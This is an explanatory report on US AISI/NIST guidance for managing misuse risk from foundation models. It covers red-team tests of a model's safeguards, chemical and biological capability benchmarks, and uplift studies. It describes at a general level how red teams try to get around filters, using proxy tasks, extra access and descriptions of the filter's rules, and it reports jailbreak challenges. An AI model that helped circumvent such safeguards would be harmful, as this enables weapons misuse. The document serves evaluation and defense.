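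A developer in this position could limit the realistic tests to the most serious threat profiles. It could also assume that the model has the ability and rely on safeguards, as Anthropic did for a time with Claude Opus 4. The second option avoids further capability tests, but preventing misuse then depends on whether the safeguards work.

### What NIST has published since

NIST has published more detailed advice on some of these methods since the second draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. As of December 2026, NIST appears not to have finalised the draft.

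AI 800-2 advises technical staff on testing language models and AI agents with automated benchmarks, from choosing and running a benchmark to analysing and reporting the results. NIST says that these benchmarks cannot meet every testing objective, but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. They are mostly the cheap tests in Appendix C, in which a model works alone and a computer grades it. A developer can use the misuse guidance to decide which dangers to test for, and AI 800-2 to run automated benchmarks properly.

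Some of the practices in NIST's AI 800-2 draft would make misuse tests more useful. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft includes advice on finding bugs in a test, estimating uncertainty, releasing transcripts and qualifying claims based on the results. It also notes that assessments of serious risks may need to focus on a model's best or worst behaviour. That focus suits misuse tests because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

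The Princeton researchers mainly criticize the draft for concentrating on accuracy and treating repeated runs as optional. They tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that the same model often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

Running a model several times on the same task helps measure misuse risk, as well as how dependable the model is for honest users. Suppose two models each score 70%. One always fails the same 30% of tasks, while the other has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If an attacker can try each task five times, the first model still completes 70% of them, but the second completes 99.8%. Consistency on the first try matters more for attacks in which a failed attempt alerts the victim or wastes scarce materials. Princeton University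 researchers found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. But they did not test harmful tasks, so this finding may not apply to a cyberattack or a laboratory procedure.

AI 800-3 is about what a benchmark score means. NIST distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, how well a model does on the benchmark's questions, from *generalized accuracy*, how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

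Repeating a benchmark can average out a model's inconsistency, but only adding questions can reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a model always answers the same 100 questions in a 200-question benchmark correctly and always gets the other 100 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, however often the developer repeats the test. Its generalized accuracy is much less certain, about 50% plus or minus seven points, because a different 200 questions might include more or fewer that it can answer. If a model instead has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the margin after ten runs is only about two points by either measure.

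NIST recommends considering a statistical method called a generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the two determine the chance *p* of a correct answer:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

A model has an even chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty. The method treats the questions' difficulties as a sample from a wider range, so it can estimate performance on questions outside the benchmark. In NIST's analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods but had narrower margins of error. It requires more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

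In the previous section's proxy comparisons, the developer of model B hopes to show that its model scores "significantly lower" than model A. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The developer cares about laboratory troubleshooting in general, so it should use generalized accuracy. Even then, the result applies only to questions like those in the test, and better statistics cannot establish how much a model that answers them well would help someone working in a laboratory.

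## How should red teams test a model's safeguards?

Under Practice 4.2, a red team tests Heron's refusals, which would interfere with a test of what Heron can do.

A developer has to keep the two kinds of test apart to make sense of a failed attack. Suppose a red team spends a month trying to get ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) out of Heron, and ends up with code that does not run. The safeguards may have held. Or the team may have got past them, only to find that Heron can't write ransomware. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests testing the model without its safeguards, with them, and as part of a product. Comparing the first two helps to separate the explanations:

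| Safeguards off | Safeguards on | What the developer learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team succeeds | Team succeeds | The safeguards do not stop a team like this one |
| Team succeeds | Team fails | The safeguards probably made the difference |
| Team fails | Team fails | Very little about the safeguards, since Heron or the team may lack the ability |

"Red team" has other meanings. In Practice 3.1, cybersecurity red teams try to break into the developer's systems, for instance to steal the model's weights. In a study of biological attacks by RAND, a research organisation, red teams were groups who planned attacks with and without AI. The red teams in Practice 4.2 mostly start with access the developer has given them and try to use it for something forbidden.

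### Setting the goal

NIST recommends giving the red team a clearly defined task and a measure of success. If every answer other than a refusal counts as a success, a team can score well by collecting replies that wouldn't help anyone cause harm. The measure also can't require an attack on a real hospital, since the team isn't allowed to carry one out.

Red teams therefore often need a proxy task. The institute says this task should be at least as easy as causing the real harm, for the same reason that applies to the screening tests in the previous section. The developer has to consider how complex the task is and how much difficulty the safeguards add.

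The second part is easy to get wrong. Suppose the proxy is an attack on a practice network, and the instructions require the team to describe the whole crime to Heron. The filter blocks every request. A real gang would have no reason to reveal so much, so the proxy was harder than the crime and the result is falsely reassuring. The opposite mistake is to choose a proxy so harmless that it doesn't trigger the safeguards, such as finding a flaw in a toy program. The team will probably succeed without the developer learning anything about the filter.

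In joint comments on the first draft, the civil-liberties group CDT and the research institute Data & Society (2024) also warned that a model's success at a proxy goal may not mean it could help with the real one. They wanted developers to say how uncertain such inferences are.

### Choosing the team

The second draft recommends choosing a red team for its ability to succeed, considering its expertise, independence from the developer, diversity of perspectives, and any incentives that conflict with its goal. The developer should also give the team incentives to complete the task and hold it accountable for doing so.

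Conflicting incentives can weaken a red team's testing even when nobody is dishonest. Employees whose bonuses depend on Heron's launch date may stop looking for flaws a little early, and so may an outside firm that hopes for next year's contract. Paying a bonus for each successful attack helps in both cases, but unless the bonus depends on severity, the team may pursue many easy attacks and neglect a serious one.

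CDT and Data & Society wanted every team to include specialists in the harm being tested, because a team cannot test a method of misuse it has not thought of. They also warned against choosing specialists too narrowly. A team of experts in complex cyberattacks might overlook phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over a password. For sexual imagery made without consent, they suggested including people who work to prevent gender violence.

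An expert on hospitals or viruses is not necessarily good at getting past an AI model's safeguards. The institute says the team should have at least as much information about the model as an attacker would, and that the developer should state what the team does not know about how the safeguards work. CDT and Data & Society would go further and have developers teach teams the known techniques. They point out that effective techniques are generally public, so attackers with no special skill can use them. A developer could recruit specialists in these techniques, train the other members, or hand out written instructions, though CDT and Data & Society expect the cheaper options to produce weaker teams.

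### How much access to give

The institute asks developers to consider levels of access ranging from limited use through an API, which lets other software use the model, to direct access to the model's code and parameters.

The lowest level of access at which the red team succeeds matters for the release. If a team can misuse Heron only when it has the weights, selling access over the internet may be acceptable so long as nobody steals them, but publishing them would not be. Letting customers train the model further through an API falls between these two cases. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted in the first draft that such training can greatly limit the developer's options for preventing customers from getting past its safeguards. A test with ordinary accounts would therefore be a poor guide to a service that offers it.

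The setting should match the planned release in other ways too. CDT and Data & Society say that if customers will use the model behind a filter, the red team should test it with that filter in place. If the product can search the web, run code or take long series of actions without supervision, the team should have the same features. These features can make the model more useful to an attacker and create new weaknesses.

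Legal protection is part of access too, because a developer's terms of service usually forbid what a red team has to try. The institute suggests that developers waive those terms and legal liability. In the first draft, it suggested indemnifying the team, which would normally mean covering its costs if someone else sued. Indemnity is probably worth more to a small firm than the developer's promise not to sue.

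Waiving the terms can also distort the test. Suppose Heron's developer closes the accounts of customers who repeatedly ask for help with attacks. If it leaves the red team's accounts open, the test leaves out a safeguard that a real gang would face. It would be better to close the team's accounts as usual and let the team open new ones, as a gang might.

Testing can continue after release. Under Practices 6.4 and 6.5, a developer promises not to sue or ban outside researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws, and pays them for the flaws they find. It can also consider giving vetted researchers a version with fewer safeguards. Titus and Langevin (2024) supported "safe harbors", which protect good-faith researchers, in *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document*. Their organisation, the Federation of American Scientists,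 has proposed putting these protections into law.

### Making up for the attacker's advantages

A gang may have months to work on Heron, while a red team has a few weeks. NIST lists this among the field's main difficulties. It says developers may be unable to match an attacker's time, resources or rare expertise, and that a fully realistic imitation of an attack may be dangerous or unethical.

NIST's guidance recommends that developers compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's, and close the gap as far as possible. Where a gap remains, they can consider making the team's task easier by giving it more access than an attacker would have or by dividing a complex task into pieces. For example, if a team has worked out how to get one of three necessary pieces of code from Heron, the developer could give it the second and let it spend its remaining time on the third.

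A red team's failure is more convincing when the team had this kind of help, but its success is harder to interpret. If a team succeeds after receiving a description of the filter's rules, the developer still has to judge whether an outsider could work out the same rules by trial and error. NIST gives no method for calculating how many weeks of an attacker's time such help replaces.

### Planning an exercise for Heron

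Take the threat profile of the gang that extorts money from hospitals. Say it has three members, one of them a mediocre programmer, and that they can spend six months on the attack. The developer plans to sell access to Heron over the internet, behind a filter. Its plan for the exercise might look like this (all details invented):

| Element | Plan |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | Get Heron to write code that takes over the records server in a practice hospital network |
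| Measure of success | The code works without repairs by the team |
| Team | Two specialists in testing AI safeguards, a ransomware investigator and a hospital security engineer, all from an outside firm |
| Pay | A fixed fee, plus a bonus for each success that depends on its severity |
| Time | Three weeks for the main test, or 480 working hours in total |
| Access in the main test | Ordinary customer accounts, which the developer closes as usual |
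| Extra help | A description of the filter's rules |
| Further tests | Heron without the filter, then Heron without any safeguards |
| Legal protection | Written permission, and a promise to cover claims by others |

The rule against repairs exists because this team is more skilled than the gang. The investigator could probably fix faulty code, or take over the server without Heron's help. If repairs were allowed, a success might reflect the team's skill rather than Heron's.

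Suppose the team succeeds in two days with all safeguards off and in nine days with only the filter off, but fails in the main test. Heron can evidently do the task, so the safeguards stopped the team, and the filter seems to have contributed a good deal. The filter's contribution matters because anyone who ran a published copy of Heron could leave the filter out.

### What a failure is worth

The developer would like to conclude that the gang would fail too. The gang has much more time, though: three people working 40 hours a week for 26 weeks put in 3,120 hours, which is 6.5 times as many as the red team. Suppose the red team had a 10% chance of success in its 480 hours. It would then fail nine times out of ten, so the result is no surprise. If the gang were equally skilled and its chance of success per hour stayed constant, its chance over six months would be

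1 − 0.9^6.5 ≈ 50%

So the gang could still have a 50% chance of success even after a failed exercise. The gang is less skilled than the team and lacks the description of the filter, which lowers its chances by an unknown amount. But there may be more than one gang. If 20 gangs each have an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

Hiring more teams would raise the developer's confidence only slowly. To be 95% confident that a team like this one succeeds less than 10% of the time, the developer would need 29 teams to try independently and all fail. Few developers will pay for that. More realistically, they can give one team a great deal of help and allow for the remaining doubt when estimating residual risk. The institute's definition of a margin of safety includes this case, with the example that attackers may have more time, resources and knowledge than a red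 team.

The developer can fairly report that four people with certain skills, using ordinary accounts and a description of the filter, did not get working code from Heron in 480 hours, but not that Heron's safeguards work.

A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one, since a single success shows that the safeguards can fail. If the same team just repeats its old method after a fix, the developer learns only that it has closed one gap, so the team also needs time to look for others.

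### A published test

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test of filters that Anthropic had built for its Claude models. Over about two months, 183 outside participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single approach that would get a guarded model to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for such an approach, but nobody found one.

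This test fits much of Practice 4.2 because it gave outsiders a fixed goal, a measure of success, a reward, and the kind of access that customers have. But 3,000 hours among 183 people is only about 16 hours each. A determined attacker could spend far longer and build on earlier work, which people who take part for two days mostly cannot do. The test also measured answers to questions, so it did not establish whether anyone could have turned those answers into a weapon.

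The tested filters refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic developed a version that refused fewer and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four of them got through all eight levels, and one of the four found a single approach that worked on every level. The systems and the rules differed, so the two results do not show that the public was better at this than the invited participants. But the prototype's result would have been a poor guide to how its successor performed, which is why a developer needs to test the version it intends to release.

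### What changed between the drafts

The institute loosened Practice 4.2 in several places and tightened it in others.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging misuse unlikely | Verify that an adequately resourced red team is unable to misuse the model | Evaluate whether such a team can misuse it |
| Independence | Rely on outside experts who are meaningfully independent | Consider independence among other factors |
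| Gaps between team and attacker | Account for them explicitly when interpreting the result | Resource the team as far as possible, and consider extra help |
| Proxy tasks | Follow the general advice on capability tests | Make them at least as easy as the real harm |
| How long results last | Define a period | Consider what may become public, and how quickly the developer could respond |
| Records | Results at each level of access, and the team's strategies | The team's level of success, and its own view of the outcome |

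The change in the first row means that a developer no longer needs a failed red-team exercise to justify calling misuse unlikely. Read literally, the first draft applied this condition even to models with no dangerous abilities, for which the exercise would be a waste of money. The second draft avoids that problem, but it also removes the condition for capable models, where the claim depends on the safeguards. Practice 5.1 partly makes up for this by recommending that developers have evidence that safeguards work before relying on them. The wording there is also softer, since the institute asked for "reliable evidence" in the first draft but asks for "evidence" in the second, and offers the record of safeguards on proxy models as another source.

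The weaker recommendation on independence is harder to explain from outside groups' comments. Titus and Langevin called the first draft's red-teaming advice "particularly robust" and singled out its use of independent outside experts and its ways to compensate for gaps between red teams and real attackers. CDT and Data & Society called the recommendation on independence important. Both pairs wanted a wider range of people involved, and the second draft does add diversity of perspectives. But many others commented, and some may have argued against requiring outsiders.

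There is a reasonable case for using employees, who know the safeguards best. A developer may also be more willing to explain how its filter works to them than to a contractor, and a small developer may struggle to find or afford an outside team. But people outside the company have less reason to trust an employee's report that the safeguards held. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), commenting from GovAI, wanted developers to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, so that others could better judge how far to trust the company's statements. A developer could have employees look for weaknesses during development and outsiders test the version for release.

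In its 2024 *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cautioned that evaluations could create a false sense of security because so much about AI systems and threats is uncertain. MIRI asked for measures to test whether safeguards are adequate. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) acknowledges in the second draft of its guidance that safeguards are often brittle and that few techniques exist for judging them under real-world conditions.

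Attackers share what they learn, so a red-team result from January may no longer hold in June even if the developer has changed nothing. The loss of a fixed period is therefore regrettable. The second draft's replacement is still useful, because it has developers consider whether they would hear of a weakness before the public does and whether they could fix it quickly. The answers differ sharply between a hosted model, which its developer can update within days, and a model with published weights, which its developer cannot recall. But a developer can consider both questions without saying when its result expires. If Heron's developer wrote "valid until 1 June" on its red-team report, customers would know when to ask for a new test.

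## How does the guidance measure chemical and biological risk?

In Appendix D, the U.S. AI Safety Institute adapts its general advice on misuse to chemical and biological weapons, whose risks are unusually hard to measure. Attacks with these weapons have been rare, so a developer has little history to learn from. The most realistic test would be to have someone make a dangerous agent with the model's help, but this could cause the harm the developer wants to prevent.

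### Choosing what to measure

The developer begins with the people who might attack. The institute distinguishes states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from everyone else, for whom it suggests three profiles:

- an organised violent group with some money and perhaps access to a laboratory
- an individual with advanced scientific training, such as a PhD in a relevant field
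- a lone attacker or small group with little expertise or money

For each attacker profile, the developer considers the attackers' scientific skill, available time, access to materials, and ability to use AI models, including getting past safeguards. The developer combines these profiles with broad scenarios, such as the release of a known contagious agent or the design of a new one. Only developers whose models may extend what attackers can do need this much detail. Others can usually use a simpler method, such as a comparison with a proxy model.

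The developer then considers what barriers the attackers face. *Technical barriers* are the scientific difficulties, including the need for practical know-how that people learn in a laboratory and seldom write down. A model might lower these by explaining procedures and working out why an experiment failed. *Operational barriers* include the need for equipment, money and time, and the checks that suppliers make on their customers. A model might help someone find out how much equipment they need, though it can't provide a laboratory. *Motivational barriers* keep people from trying at all. They may never have thought of using such a weapon, may believe that it is too difficult, or may fear that investigators would trace it to them. A model could make the task look manageable and reduce the need for accomplices.

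Lowering one barrier may not be enough to make an attack possible. A lone attacker who gets good scientific advice from Heron still has no laboratory, but that advice may be all that a group with a laboratory and no biologist was missing.

The institute suggests three factors for deciding which scenarios to study closely: how severe the harm would be, how much the model would add to what the attackers could already do (the counterfactual effect), and how likely the model is to get them past a barrier. It gives no rule for combining these factors, and the choice of rule can change the ranking. Suppose Heron's developer scores each factor from 1 to 5. A state laboratory making a known agent gets 5 for severity, 1 for counterfactual effect and 4 for likelihood, while a lone attacker with a less harmful agent gets 3 for each. The state laboratory ranks first if the developer adds the scores (10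 to 9), but the lone attacker ranks first if the developer multiplies them (27 to 20). Multiplying makes more sense, because a model that adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do adds almost no risk, however severe the harm would be.

### What developers know and what governments know

A developer can find out what Heron can do, but it probably doesn't know how many violent groups are interested in biological weapons. Government agencies know more about this, partly from secret information. NIST therefore suggests that agencies give developers threat profiles and information about what makes attacks succeed or fail, while developers assess how their models would affect the barriers to an attack.

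The government and a developer worked together in this way when the institute tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biological tests, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. But the institute doesn't explain in the appendix how a developer without such a relationship would get one, and says only that future work may explore how public and private expertise can fit together.

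Developers can also consult outside specialists, ideally people who understand both the science and security. The institute suggests structured methods such as the Delphi method, in which experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the others' answers, and revise their own. It wants developers to record where the experts disagree.

### The tasks and their uses

A table at the end of Appendix D lists seven categories of task that a developer could test, each with one of three *use profiles*. The profile depends on how much legitimate use the capability has.

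| Task category | Use profile | Legitimate use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bringing scientific knowledge together | Mixed dual-use | Faster research |
| Laboratory assistance | High-impact dual-use | Fewer errors in experiments |
| Laboratory automation | High-impact dual-use | Cheaper, quicker research |
| Acquiring or making agents | High-impact dual-use | Research on medical countermeasures |
| Designing agents and testing them on a computer | High-impact dual-use | Understanding agents and countering them |
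| Turning agents into weapons and spreading them | Predominantly harmful | Very little |
| Getting around security controls | Predominantly harmful | None except testing the controls |

The profiles help a developer decide how to respond to a worrying result. If Heron is good at summarising research, its developer might only verify users' identities and monitor how they use it. For laboratory assistance, the developer might also check that users belong to a recognised institution. The developer would severely restrict access to anything in the last two rows.

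NIST says that placing tasks along the path to an attack may be more useful than treating them separately. A developer could then see which step would otherwise stop the attacker and focus its tests and safeguards there.

### Benchmarks, assistant tasks and expert judgement

NIST describes four types of evaluation. One type, the uplift study, generally gives the most reliable evidence about what happens in practice, but laboratory versions are expensive. The other three test the model's answers.

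Automated benchmarks usually contain hundreds or thousands of questions, so they can cover many topics cheaply. But whoever wrote the questions has already framed the problem for the model. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to give the model, and may not be able to carry out its advice.

A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly by ruling out the other options, so the institute recommends making the wrong options plausible and asking some of the questions without options. It says open-ended questions are closer to how people use models.

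In assistant tasks, the model has to give usable guidance, from a short answer about a DNA sequence to a full laboratory protocol. Graders typically use a rubric covering accuracy, completeness and feasibility, often with credit for partly correct answers. Partial credit can mislead because a grader might give 90% to a ten-step protocol with one fatal error, even though the experiment would fail. The institute suggests checking, where possible, that the answers experts rate highly are the ones that help people succeed in uplift studies.

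In expert assessment, specialists grade the model's answers or question it freely while posing as attackers. They may find dangers that benchmarks miss. OpenAI hired biosecurity and chemistry experts from the firm Signature Science to explore whether o1, without its safeguards, could help create new weapons. They tried 34 scenarios and rated 22 as medium risk, 12 as low and none as high or critical. They found that o1 could bring together published work on new threats, but they saw no significant advantage over existing resources in designing feasible ones.

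Such ratings depend heavily on who gives them. An expert may overrate the model's usefulness to a novice, because the expert knows what to ask and notices mistakes that a novice would follow. An expert may also underrate it by dismissing an explanation as common knowledge when a novice could not have found it. The institute recommends fixed criteria and a consistent format to reduce differences between assessors, but these cannot remove a bias that all the experts share.

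An expert's high rating also doesn't show whether the model made a difference. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights had non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with only a search engine and some with a model. Specialists sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks.

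### The tests of late 2024

The institute and its British counterpart had just tested two leading models when the institute wrote Appendix D. The tests show why the institute is concerned with tools, question formats and conflicting results.

In the first test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The US institute used five sections of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical biology research. Sonnet did clearly worse than human experts on questions about laboratory protocols, scientific figures and cloning (copying and combining pieces of DNA), and about as well as the experts on reading tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts when it could run code with biology software, but much worse when it couldn't.

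A month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported similar tests of o1. Tools again helped the model with sequence questions. On cloning questions, o1's single answers seemed weaker than the experts', but its most frequent answer over 20 attempts matched their performance. The US institute also rewrote some of the sequence questions without answer options, and o1 and most of the other models scored lower on them. Many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as 380 instead of 379.

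A developer with these results could describe its model as either below or at expert level in cloning. In Appendix D, the institute advises using varied tests, recording how they differ, and being cautious when results conflict. For cloning, that means giving more weight to the higher score, especially since an attacker can also ask 20 times. The open-ended questions are harder to interpret because the lower score comes from the more realistic format, but answers that were off by one should not reassure a developer much.

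The institute recommends testing a model with the tools that human experts use, including literature search. Where images are relevant, it recommends testing the model with those too, for instance to see whether it can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment. Users may still find better tools after release, and a developer can try to forecast how much those tools would help.

The US institute was still unsure how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk, because it had no laboratory studies showing whether the model helped people. The UK institute did not publish its biological findings on either model.

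### When easy tests stop helping

In Appendix D, the U.S. AI Safety Institute says that tests simpler than the harmful task often have "limited utility" in chemistry and biology because leading models already match human experts on them. A developer therefore often can't save money in these fields by ruling out dangers early with cheap tests, the approach explained in the section on capability testing. The institute makes an exception for designing chemical or biological agents and testing them on a computer, where some simpler tests may still show differences between models.

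This admission weakens the guidance considerably, because it leaves many developers with only the harder tests. In these tests, NIST recommends using harmless substitutes for dangerous agents. Developers can ask scientists and national security experts whether working with a substitute requires the same skills, and can use several substitutes so that the conclusion doesn't depend on one.

In 2025, the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released a harder benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks how to solve problems in virology experiments. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop its 322 questions. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed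 94% of the experts it was compared with.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains why this is stronger evidence than a LAB-Bench score. The VCT covers practical know-how relevant to working with animal pathogens. In LAB-Bench's protocol questions, a model has to find errors that the test makers added to published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

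Other results from the same period support the same conclusion. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight benchmarks. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold among models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Anthropic found that Claude went from below expert level on the VCT to well above it within a year, but it still could not do expert-level science on its own at that point.

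### Where models stand in 2026

By November 2026, models that anyone can download scored well above the experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new open model, Beam, with 12 other open models on four tests of biological knowledge.

| Test | Subject | Expert reference | Beam | Best open model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General laboratory biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
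| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| VCT, second version (text only) | Virology experiments | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

On the human pathogen test, even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%. Except on the VCT, the expert reference scores are higher than the average or median expert's, according to SecureBio.

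The size of the gap partly reflects the scoring. In every test except World-Class Biology, each question lists four to ten statements or answer options, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. If every question had seven statements and errors were independent, someone who judged 80% of statements correctly would answer 21% of questions correctly (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21), and someone who judged 91% correctly would answer 52% (0.91⁷ ≈ 0.52). These are almost exactly the experts' and Beam's scores on the VCT, so a modest advantage on each statement could produce the whole gap. But the format does make guessing nearly useless, since with seven statements a blind guess would be right about once in 128 questions, compared with once in four on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

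The models answered without tools, so these scores may understate what someone could get from them with a search engine. The VCT result also excludes the 172 questions with images, although the institute specifically recommends testing models with images. Small differences between models mean little. Beam came first on the 100-question human pathogen test, but the top five models were within one percentage point of each other.

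Despite these scores, Reflection AI assessed Beam as having a "Limited" effect on the risk of biological weapons. That could be right as a judgement of marginal risk, since several other open models score about as well, but the models could still be harmful collectively. The company says that the knowledge tests do not measure whether a model improves someone's performance in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, calls the gap between o3 and the experts informative but advises reading it with the benchmark's limitations in mind.

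Benchmarks have also begun to test whether models can carry out tasks, as well as answer questions. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), models use software to complete three molecular biology tasks, including writing instructions for a laboratory robot. The paper reports that the models tested did better than the median expert on all three. The models did worst on the task with no published method. The experts had relevant PhDs or equivalent experience and up to five hours per task, but only 9 to 13 attempted each one. Three leading models refused every attempt at one task, so their ability at it remains unknown.

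In three real experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote robot instructions that correctly assembled harmless DNA. It succeeded more often than in the computer version of the test. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because a person kept sending it the error messages until its code ran, whereas in the computer version the model did not always check its own work. If they are right, a test without a human helper can understate what a model makes possible.

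Developers now distinguish between kinds of attacker when they assess their models. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models should refuse biological requests, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but did not reach Anthropic's threshold for helping experts develop new ones. Outscoring experts on a troubleshooting test cannot establish which of these two kinds of help a model can give.

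### What to keep secret

A good test report could also help an attacker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers publish their general method, the broad types of attacker they considered and how they chose their experts. Developers may need to share detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular attacks and information about specific pathogens with only a small group, which could include government agencies and outside evaluators. They should also consider whether facts that are harmless on their own would be dangerous when combined.

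Much of what outsiders need to judge a test is safe to publish, including who the experts were, how long they had and what tools the model used. Developers often leave out even this information. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, found that no single model report met all its criteria, according to Gupta and colleagues.

### The response from Johns Hopkins

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies pandemics and biological weapons, commented on both drafts. In its response to the first, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, it asked NIST to put pandemic risks first, since developers can't test for every possible biological accident or crime. The second draft partly does this by singling out contagious agents in its discussion of severity.

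The center also wanted the guidance to cover large AI models built for biology. It argued that one such model, ESM3, meets every part of the official definition of a dual-use foundation model. ESM3 was trained on data from 2.78 billion proteins, and its largest version has 98 billion parameters. The institute left specialised chemical and biological models out of Appendix D, so the center repeated the request in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The appendix only briefly mentions testing whether a chatbot can help a novice use such specialised models, and the center also asked for more emphasis on this testing.

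In the same response, the center praised Appendix D but wanted more on accidental harm, which the institute covers in one sentence. Most people who use AI for biology mean well, so the center expects accidents to cause a significant share of the harm. For example, a model might give someone instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic.

Testing could also cause accidents. The center fears that developers will feel pressure to confirm worrying results in a laboratory, and so carry out dangerous experiments that nobody would otherwise have done. In the appendix, the institute says that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use safe substitutes. The center wants the institute to recommend outright that developers not make dangerous contagious agents to test their models. That seems right, because a developer can act on a strong suspicion without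 making such an agent to confirm it.

The center's first request was for studies of whether safeguards reduce risk. The institute asks developers to document how their safeguards will lower risk, but the center points out that developers first need to know which safeguards work. The center suggests adding groups to an uplift study, each using the model with a different level of safeguards. Suppose 4% of novices complete a laboratory task without AI, 24% with an unguarded version of Heron, and 9% with a guarded one. The safeguards would then remove 15 of the 20 percentage points that Heron adds.

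Such a study would be hard to design because the laboratory task has to be a harmless substitute, and Heron's filter would normally let harmless requests through. The developer would have to set the filter to treat the substitute task as forbidden, then show that it blocks those requests about as reliably as it blocks dangerous ones.

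## What makes a good study of whether AI helps people do biology, and what have such studies found?

A model that outscores virologists on a test may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Uplift studies can test whether a model helps by comparing people who work with it to people who work without it.

### Three types of study

In Appendix D, the U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes three types of study. In *task operational* studies, people do a task on a computer, such as analysing a DNA sequence. In *end-to-end operational* studies, they plan an attack from the first idea to the release of an agent, but carry out none of it. In *full laboratory* studies, they do real experiments, normally with a harmless substitute for the dangerous agent.

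A planning study can cover steps that a laboratory study usually leaves out, such as getting equipment without attracting attention. But a plan that experts rate highly can still fail in the laboratory. A laboratory study shows whether people can carry out the steps it includes, because researchers can see whether the cells grow or die.

### What the institute recommends

The recommendations in the left-hand column come from Appendix D. The right-hand column gives a problem that each one helps to prevent.

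| Recommendation | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| A control group that works without the model | Novices might have succeeded with a search engine alone |
| Enough participants to rule out a worrying effect | A small study can miss a large effect |
| Participants whose expertise matches the threat profile | Results for biology graduates may not apply to a lone attacker with no training |
| A preliminary test of skill, instead of participants' own reports | People misjudge how skilled they are |
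| Time to get used to the model | Clumsy prompting can hide what the model could do |
| Realistic time limits, and several attempts at laboratory tasks | People often fail the first time and then improve a lot |
| No sharing of information between groups | The control group could get the model's advice second-hand |
| Several measures of success | A model might make people faster or more confident without changing how many finish |
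| Attention to the best performers | A small average gain can hide a large gain for a few people |
| Graders who do not know which group produced the work | Graders may favour the result they expect |
| Well-motivated experts with all the usual tools, as a baseline | Experts who make little effort make the model look better than it is |

The advice on the best performers matters because an attack needs only one success, so the number of people who complete the whole task is more important than the average score. Suppose 100 novices work with Heron and 100 work without it. Six people with Heron complete the task, compared with one without it, but the average score is only slightly higher with Heron, at 42 out of 100 instead of 40. Heron would look harmless if the study reported only the average.

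It is hard to keep the control group from using AI. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that search engines increasingly include AI and that participants can use a chatbot at home. Either kind of exposure is likely to improve the control group's results and make the model's effect look smaller.

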